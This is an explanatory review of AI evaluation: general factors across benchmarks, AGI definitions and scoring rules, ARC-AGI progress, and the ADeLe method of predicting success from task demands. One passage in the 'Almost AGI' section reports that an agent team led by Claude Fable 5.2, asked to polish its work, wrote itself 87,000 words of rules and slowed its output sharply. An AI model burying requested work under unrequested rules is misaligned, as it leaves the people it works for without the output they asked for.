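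The formula is compensatory, meaning a strong ability can make up for a weak one. On a test that loads equally on two abilities, with a difficulty of 2, someone with abilities of 3 and −1 has the same expected score (50%) as someone with 1 and 1. A non-compensatory formula multiplies a separate curve for each ability. With difficulties of 0, the uneven test-taker would score 26% and the even one 53%. The non-compensatory formula is closer to process overlap theory, in which one weak process can hold back a whole performance, and it seems more realistic for a task that requires both reading a screen and planning. But the lab's non-compensatory fit did not converge, and a mixture of the two formulas made worse predictions. With so few scores per test-taker, these results are weak evidence about which formula is true.

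The lab named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most purely.

| Ability | Some of the tests that define it | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Above average people, roughly level with educated non-specialists, below specialists |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP (chemistry and biology) | Above every human group |
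| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | Roughly level with educated non-specialists |
| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but no leading model has taken these tests |

The science result is less impressive than it looks, because the ability tested seems to consist mostly of remembering facts from a whole field. On the chemistry questions in WMDP, specialists with doctorates scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. Every model since 2023 is above every human group on this ability, yet the models of 2023 were plainly not better chemists than people with doctorates in the subject.

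Four abilities predicted held-out scores far better than one did, with a log-likelihood about 1,000 higher (standard error 33). Only about 50 of the scores come from people, so much of this gain probably reflects differences among the AI models.

The positions of the human groups are much less certain. Only 6% of the score matrix has entries, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fit such data equally well, so repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of abilities. To get a single set, the lab had to add two assumptions. One is a strict ordering of people, with specialists at least as good as educated non-specialists at everything and a committee at least as good as its members. The other is a mild preference for solutions in which each new release in a family of models improves on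 the last. The program still found two solutions when it used the ordering alone, and also when it used both assumptions with three abilities instead of four.

Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those six, the best models have passed average people in fluid intelligence. In the other four, they have not, but they are about to pass every human group in agentic work. Both versions fit the scores equally well, so we can't tell from the data whether models have passed the average person at abstract reasoning.

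In the lab's list of human scores, none of the specialists' scores comes from an abstract puzzle, so their high position in fluid intelligence depends heavily on the assumption that they are at least as good as non-specialists. Top performers have two scores, one on a mixed set of reasoning problems and one on guessing where pictures were taken. For agentic work, the only clear human result is 72% by non-specialists on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. The lab's forecast that models will pass top performers in fluid intelligence by mid-2028 therefore depends mostly on its assumptions.

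### What tests of basic cognition add

When models are compared only with one another, a single factor still explains most of the variation in their scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks, including science, programming, competition mathematics and two tests of agents. Parallel analysis supported keeping one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, and both agent tests loaded above 0.8. As in the earlier studies, mixing large and small models probably strengthens the factor.

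Factor analysis misses any skill that all the test-takers are equally bad at, so Haznitrama and colleagues also adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. They gave these tests to ten models, most from 2025, and to small groups of young adults.

In the spatial working memory test, the player searches several boxes for a hidden token. Each time the player finds it, it moves to a box that has not held it before, until every box has held it. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by 1 minus the share of guesses that were avoidable errors, such as reopening a box known to be empty. A player who found all 8 tokens in 20 guesses, with 2 avoidable errors, would score 0.9. Models always have the full history of moves, so the fair comparison is with people who also had it.

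| Spatial working memory, easy version | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| 11 people | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Six other models | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.04 |

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember, whereas models struggle to use information they already have. For the weaker models, the table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that they can't read positions from a picture. They keep track of boxes almost perfectly when the boxes are numbers in a text. Grok 4.1 Fast spent an average of 51 of its 64 guesses on boxes that did not exist. On a harder image version, GPT-5 found every token but scored 0.63 because it made many errors. Its score rose to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture.

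On Raven's matrices, where the test-taker completes a grid of patterns, people did better than models with pictures but worse than some models with text. With pictures, people averaged 81%, according to the creators of the picture set, while the best of the ten models got about 49% and GPT-5 about 28%. With strings of letters, digits and symbols instead of shapes, nine people averaged 43% on the multiple-choice version, while GPT-5 got 54% and Grok 4 Fast 69%. The picture and text items are different puzzles, and the text rules concern things like the number of vowels in a string, which people find tedious to check, so the reversal isn't purely an effect of seeing versus reading. Models did best on the third test, sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning, and several reached the human range.

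Models' average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, so the battery mostly ranks models along the same general dimension as those benchmarks. Raven's matrices with pictures were an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09, but with ten models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The battery is more informative about how models differ from people. People largely agreed with one another on which versions of the memory and card tests were harder, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between any two people. Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) and GPT-5 (0.72) followed the human pattern about as closely, but the other eight models' correlations with it were near zero or negative.

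### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a much larger set of tests that people find easy. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong in four tries and at least three of four people got it right.

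Kelly and colleagues ran each of 18 models six times on every question. The usual score is the share of correct answers. The questions come in families of four, and the stricter score is the chance that four tries on each question in a family, 16 in all, are all correct. If a model gets one question right in five of six runs, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is 5/15, or one third. If it gets the other three questions in the family right every time, the family scores 33%, although 96% of the individual answers are right.

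The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score. Differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict score. Much of this happens because small error rates add up over 16 tries.

Kelly and colleagues argue that the leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they almost always solve at least one question in a family. This is a lenient standard, since one success in 16 tries is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right every time. It got about 2% wrong every time, which looks more like a small set of blind spots than unreliability. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from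 questions it sometimes got wrong.

In most of the question families where one of the top 12 models failed, it failed only one of the four questions. But models from different companies often fail the same one. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three questions produced only 11 failures in total. Checking one model's answer against another's is therefore unreliable for questions like this.

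Working alone with pen and paper, people got 91% of the final originals right, but the researchers had already removed the questions that people often missed. Before that, people got 80% right. On a single try, the five best models are more accurate than people. Nobody has measured people on the strict score. If each person always gave the same answer to a question, and mistakes on different questions were independent, people would get a whole family right about 68% of the time (0.908⁴). The true figure could be lower if people also made random mistakes between tries, or higher if a few careless people made most of the mistakes. Even so, the best models may well be more consistent than people on questions chosen to make models fail.

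People and models still tend to make mistakes on different kinds of tasks. On the full set of candidate questions, people were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). Models ranged from 98% on the mathematical tasks to 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. Perceptual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include a picture. Longer reasoning did little to reduce these perceptual errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned briefly instead of at length, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical tasks but by only 3 on vision.

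### Whether the gap is closing or moving

The gap between people and AI systems on abstract puzzles has nearly closed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two members of the public, which people often shorten to "humans score 100%". But *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates that, on average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried a task solved it, so the average person scored at most 53%, and GPT-5.2 had already passed that. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on these puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

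ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Every leading model scored below 1% at its launch in March 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes between moves, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning. With that software and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

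So part of the earlier gap came from how the test was run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found the same with GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning. People's average on the box-and-token test also rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see their past moves.

The remaining gap in vision is shrinking too. On the visual families of Humanity's First Exam, the strict score rose from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 31% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62% for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra does about as well on vision as on spatial tasks or everyday reasoning, and only its mathematical score (98%) is clearly higher.

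These gains may overstate the progress, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed in the middle of 2026. Newer models could do well on them and still fail just as many easy questions that nobody has written yet. Such questions were not hard to find in the summer of 2026. For all but six of the 321 original questions, the researchers were able to write four variants that also made some model fail. The results also don't show how often such questions come up in ordinary use, because the set contains only questions that models were known to fail.

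## Measuring how general one system is

The general factors described so far are calculated from correlations across many systems, so they don't measure how general any single system is. To measure that, researchers list the abilities a general system should have, test the system on each, and decide how to combine the results. Most of the lists come from human psychology, because researchers usually want to know how close a system is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

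### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy and gives each 10 percentage points, divided among narrower skills. The points for reasoning are 4 for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and for working out an unstated rule from feedback.

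| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

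Ten of the 30 points that separate the two models come from images and sound, which GPT-4 could not handle at all in this assessment. Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories. Tasks for this ability include recalling the ending of a story the user shared yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week.

The definition is a list of task descriptions with examples rather than a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time, and developers have no single set of questions to train on. But two evaluators can reach different totals, a drawback Hendrycks and colleagues accept. An earlier version of their own paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%.

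The project's website shows scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no official score exists for a model from 2026. Long-term memory would be the hardest entry to update, because agents now keep notes. Frieder (2026) built a system to play puzzle games, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. It records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, which it can read after its working context has been cleared. Notes like these could be enough for an agent to recall a story from the day before. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe similar workarounds, such as very long contexts and web search, as "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. An evaluator who checks only whether the task gets done might give several points for memory, while one who looks for the underlying ability might give none.

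### What an average hides

Adding up the points is equivalent to averaging them, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. A system with nine abilities at 100% and one at zero gets 90%, the same as a system with all ten at 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

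Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the way the scores are combined. The generalised mean of *n* scores is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the scores) as *p* approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, and approaches the lowest score as *p* goes to minus infinity.

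| Profile | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities at 90% | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| Nine at 100%, one at 1% | 90 | 63 | 9 | 1 |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stricter rules separate the two systems, but they are extremely sensitive to scores near zero. Raising one ability from 0% to 1% lifts the geometric mean from 0% to 63%, even though few tests could detect such a small improvement.

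Fourati averages *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces that score with a millionth of full marks. On the latest scores, this gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 15%, whereas replacing the zero with 1% would give 39%.

Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, about 10% or 18% depending on the model version. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common scale.

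A better way to choose a rule is to ask how many abilities a typical task needs. Suppose that a score of 90% means a 90% chance of getting that part of a task right, that the parts succeed or fail independently, and that each task needs a random selection of the ten abilities. The two systems would then complete these shares of their tasks:

| Abilities needed per task | Ten abilities at 90% | Nine at 100%, one at 0% |
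|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 80% |
| 5 | 59% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 0% |

The average is fair to both systems if each task needs only one or two abilities. The minimum is more accurate if every task needs all ten, and most work is probably somewhere in between. The minimum also gives odd results for people, since a blind mathematician would score close to zero for visual processing and so would count as having almost no general intelligence.

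The weights are open to a similar objection. Three of the ten abilities concern memory and only one concerns reasoning, so memory counts three times as much. If storage and retrieval counted as one ability, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61%. Tripling the weight of its three best abilities would raise the total to 72%, and tripling the weight of its three worst would lower it to 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they chose equal weights to reward breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. That is a fair defence of the profile, but the total still depends heavily on the choice of weights.

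### From levels to profiles

An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), rates performance and generality separately, without calculating a total. The performance levels, from lowest to highest, are "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman". Generality has only two values, narrow and general. A program that plays only Go can therefore rank far above a chatbot in performance without being any closer to AGI. According to *AGI Defined*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the paper classified the large multimodal models of the time as "emerging AGI".

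The scheme has only two values for generality, so it can't show that one general system is broader than another. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel use more grades, ranging from narrow assistants for one task to general-purpose systems. They grade autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity separately. A self-driving car, for example, can be highly autonomous without being general. These grades are useful for deciding what rules an agent needs but too coarse to track progress from one model to the next.

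DeepMind's newer proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), gives a system a profile of abilities without an overall score. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. Burnell also led the 2023 study that found three factors in language models' scores.

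Several kinds of task would test each faculty, and the tasks would be kept private so that developers can't train on them. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperforms. A system below the human median on any faculty would have a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations.

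Being above the median on all ten faculties is a high standard that few people meet. If people's scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, which is typical of human mental tests, one person in eleven would meet it. That would fall to about one in a thousand if the faculties were unrelated. A system could therefore miss this standard and still have a stronger profile than most people.

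The framework has no results for real systems yet, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues say good tests are missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to create tests for the framework.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as part of the system. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues would test the whole product, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't reveal its components and users get the whole product. But if a system can search the web during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. The researchers require, at minimum, that people taking the test get the same tools. What evaluators include can affect the score more than which model they test, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on the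 ARC-AGI-3 games showed.

### Whether human categories fit machines

Both lists of ten use categories developed for people, which may not suit AI. Psychologists identified the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities by finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and models' scores need not group the same way. Ilić and Gignac looked for four of these abilities in language models' scores and did not find them.

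Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that the account of human abilities they use is the best tested. This is reasonable if the ten abilities are only a checklist of what an educated adult can do, since a checklist can be complete even if its items don't form natural groups. It is less convincing if the scores are supposed to reveal separate parts of the AI system, as when they compare the abilities to parts of an engine whose weakest part limits its power.

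Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues make a weaker claim. They describe what a system can do, not how it does it, and they think some human abilities will probably prove irrelevant to AI. They also expect AI systems to have abilities that people lack. Language models, for example, already take in text directly, while people have to see, hear or touch it. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of their ten abilities, whereas Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Leaving speed out of the Hendrycks list would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 60%.

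### Generality as a clean cut-off

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a measure that requires a difficulty for every task but no list of abilities. Because no system can do everything, they call a system general if it succeeds at nearly all tasks up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. A specialised system fails some easy tasks and succeeds at some hard ones.

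Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the system completes. Its capability Ψ is the area under this curve, its spread *S* measures how gradually the curve falls, and its generality Γ is the inverse of the spread:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

*S* = √(2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/*S*

These are the usual formulas for a mean and a standard deviation, with ψ(*h*) treated as the chance that the system's limit on a randomly chosen kind of task is above *h*. Three invented systems show how systems of equal capability can differ in generality:

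| Tasks completed | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 5, none beyond | 5 | 0 | Unlimited |
| All up to 4, half from 4 to 6, none beyond | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half at every difficulty up to 10, none beyond | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

Unlike a general factor, this number describes one system without reference to others. It also keeps generality separate from capability, so a weak system can be more general than a strong one.

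The weak point of a generality score is its dependence on how difficulty is measured. If tasks are rated hard when people often fail them, a model that proves theorems but miscounts coffee mugs gets a low generality score. If they are rated hard when models often fail them, counting mugs becomes a hard task and the same model looks much more general. The results of Humanity's First Exam showed that the two ratings do differ. Rating difficulty by what a task demands, rather than by who fails it, would avoid this choice.

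### How quickly a system learns

All of these measures describe what a system can already do. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A system scores higher the further it has to generalise beyond what it has seen, and lower the more prior knowledge and experience it needs. If two players reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but by this definition the first has shown far more intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai's distinction between intelligence and achievement rests on a similar idea.

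ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it measures experience by counting the player's moves. To set the human standard, it tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, both released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra then did far better, and Faisal reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra when run with software that preserves its reasoning. Smaller systems have also done well. The winner of the 2026 contest scored 72.56%. Frieder's system, which ran an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours, scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard.

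At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human standard, which is demanding because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

This shows that a model can learn an unfamiliar game from very little experience of it, but not that the model learns efficiently in Chollet's full sense, because the count of moves leaves out everything the model learned in training. ARC Prize tries to limit the advantage a model gets from training by using games that require only basic knowledge, such as how objects behave. But a model may have practised on many similar puzzles, and nobody outside the company can check. Frieder also attributes the system's results to many design and training choices rather than to any one component, so some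 of the relevant knowledge came from its engineer.

ARC Prize itself says a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, each has a definite goal, and the same move always has the same effect. They also test learning within one game, whereas much human skill comes from repeating long, complicated tasks.

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests this second kind of learning by having models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported little evidence that models improved with experience. This finding is consistent with the score of zero for memory storage in the table above, although a model that remembers its earlier games could also fail to improve if it draws the wrong lessons from them. The finding may be out of date, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later.

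### "Almost" AGI

Other judgements of generality come from people who give a new model a wide variety of work. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, did this with Claude Fable 5.2 shortly before its release in November (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He counts a system as AGI if it matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work that people do on a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs, of which computer work is only a part. By this standard, he judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

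Mollick deliberately chose tasks outside the areas that developers concentrate on. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with a few lit keys into a games console, and it read the code of the programs that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on the first try. When he asked it to start a business, it compared 22 ideas and planned a service that tells equipment sellers which public projects are coming up, using the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped the experiment before the business opened, so it didn't test whether Fable 5.2 could run the business.

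Fable 5.2's weaknesses were mostly in taste and judgement. It rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on each of 35 major works. Mollick found no major factual errors, but the first version was joyless and the next was a childish game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but had not identified any of them itself.

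Another weakness was failing to stop at the right point. A Chinese article about the experiments, 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), reports that a team of agents led by Fable 5.2 built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. Mollick then told it to polish those worlds instead of building new ones. It created a bureaucracy for itself, with 87,000 words of rules, and output fell to about ten worlds a day.

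The label "Jagged AGI" is too loose to measure progress. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick applying it to o3 and Gemini 2.5 in April 2025. Mollick's reason was that the models were so unreliable that it took an expert to find out where they worked. The same label was still applied in November 2026 to much stronger models, whose problem was no longer simple errors or invented facts.

The definition itself is more useful because it makes clear how much failure it allows. A system needs to match most experts at most tasks, so it could be very bad at a large minority of them and still qualify. Fable 5.2 didn't qualify because it was weak at judging whether a piece of work is any good, which is part of almost all open-ended work. A low score for judgement therefore affects more tasks than an equally low score for hearing. This weakness also helps explain why Fable 5.2 fell short when Epoch tested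 it on the work of Epoch's own staff.

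## Predicting success from what a task demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) rates the difficulty of each task by the abilities it requires rather than by which models fail it. Its method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), uses 18 scales that the researchers defined in advance, whereas factor analysis finds capabilities in the correlations between models' scores. ADeLe measures a model on each scale using only that model's own successes and failures.

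Eleven of the scales cover general capabilities, such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and of everyday facts. The other two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that similar questions have appeared on the internet or in textbooks. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer, and it matters because someone is more likely to make a mistake in ten easy sums than in one. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess fails, which is 75% with four options.

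### From a question to a prediction

Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 roughly match elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 should be able to solve a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 and one in 1,000 a level 4. These proportions are meant to make level 3 in logic comparable with level 3 in chemistry, but Zhou and colleagues have not yet calibrated the levels on samples of people.

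OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to every question. One was a medical question about a 58-year-old man, and Zhou and colleagues give its full set of ratings, which include these:

| Scale | Demand | Counts towards this scale's curve? |
|---|---|---|
| Applied sciences, including medicine | 5 | Yes |
| Natural sciences | 4 | No |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | No |

The last column follows from a rule for separating the scales. A question counts towards a scale's curve only if none of its other demands is higher than its demand on that scale. If a model fails this question, the medical knowledge it requires is a more likely reason than the logic, so the failure is weak evidence about the model's logic.

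The next step is to plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 3,785 questions qualified for the natural sciences scale, and the curve crossed 50% at a demand of 4.3, which is the model's ability on this scale. The medical question has a natural science demand of 4, so judging by that demand alone, the model would have slightly better than even odds of answering correctly. To have even odds on the medical content, it would also need an ability of 5 in applied sciences.

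Unlike an average score, this ability doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama got 62% of the 3,785 questions right. If the test included 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5, Llama's average would fall below 40%. But its success rate at each level would be the same, so its ability would still be 4.3.

Strictly speaking, the published abilities are areas under the curves. For a curve 1/(1 + e^(*k*(*x* − *A*))), which crosses 50% at demand *A* with steepness *k*, the area to the right of zero is ln(1 + e^(*kA*))/*k*. With *A* = 4 and a steep curve (*k* = 2), the area is 4.00. With *A* = 0.5 and a flat curve (*k* = 0.5), it is 1.65, so a weak model's published ability can be noticeably higher than its 50% point.

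Estimating the ability of strong models requires extrapolation, because the best ones still succeed fairly often at level 5, where the ratings stop. To make the success curve come down, Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary result of 0% at level 20 and give it half of the total weight. An ability score above 5 therefore depends partly on this assumption.

A person can compare a model's abilities with a new question's demands to see where the model is likely to fail. But for their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest on each model's results. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which estimates the chance of success by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the demand for logic is above 3. Each forest takes a question's 19 demand ratings as input and doesn't use the ability scores, so its accuracy is evidence for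 the demand ratings and only indirectly for the ability profiles.

### How accurate the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Six of the models came from OpenAI, five from Meta and four from DeepSeek. A table on the project's website, the ADeLe Team's *ADeLe v1.0*, lists 16,308 questions because its total for the MMLU-Pro benchmark is 200 too high. The individual tasks add up to 16,108.

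They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. A model's average score is the same for every question, so using it as the predictor also gives 0.5. The same is true of methods like BenchPress, which estimate a model's total score on a benchmark, if they assign that total to every question.

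The two stronger baselines were a random forest that used the average of standard numerical codes for the words in the question, and a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the question. The preprint of the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) lists the results for each model. The averages below give more weight to models that got more questions right.

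| Questions to predict | Demand ratings, range across models | Demand ratings, average | Word codes, average | Fine-tuned model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from known tasks | 0.77 to 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.73 to 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On known tasks, the demand ratings only match the fine-tuned model, but the forest that uses them trains in four seconds on a laptop, while the fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor. On unfamiliar tasks, the ratings do better. The word codes fall below 0.5 on new benchmarks, plausibly because words that tend to appear in hard questions in one benchmark tend to appear in easy questions in another.

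The test on left-out tasks is easier than it sounds because 14 of the 63 tasks are subjects from MMLU-Pro. A forest tested on the physics questions may have been trained on the chemistry questions, which have the same format. Leaving out whole benchmarks is closer to giving a model a new kind of work. On that test, the demand ratings lose nearly all their advantage over the fine-tuned model for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study (0.710 versus 0.704).

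The predicted probabilities are also well calibrated, meaning that when questions are given a 70% chance of success, the model gets about 70% of them right. The average gap between predicted and actual success was about 1 percentage point on known tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. For the fine-tuned model, the gaps were 4, 8 and 12 points. Calibration matters to anyone who wants to pass a question to a person whenever the predicted chance of success is below, say, 90%.

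Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be an AUROC rather than an accuracy. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.88 on new questions from known tasks and 0.85 on new tasks. The two measures can differ a lot. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so always predicting success would be 71% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

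The questions were also more clear-cut than those people ask at work. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 questions and removed 27% of them. They first dropped those that GPT-4o rated worst for having a wrong official answer, being subjective or being ambiguous. They then dropped about 12% of the rest because two grading models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. This filtering is sensible for testing the method, but much ordinary work is subjective or ambiguous, and the results don't show how well the ratings would predict success on such work.

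### What benchmarks turn out to measure

Researchers can also use demand ratings to check whether a benchmark tests what its creators say it tests. Zhou and colleagues set two conditions. On each scale a benchmark is meant to measure, its questions should have an average demand of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that they are neither trivial nor all equally hard. On every other scale, the average should be below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions.

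MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but its demands were high and varied enough only on the scale for attention, the ability to find the relevant details in a long text. A civil service exam that is supposed to test logical reasoning met that standard only for knowledge of applied and social sciences. MMLU-Pro is supposed to cover knowledge and reasoning in general, but it met the standard only for knowledge of applied sciences.

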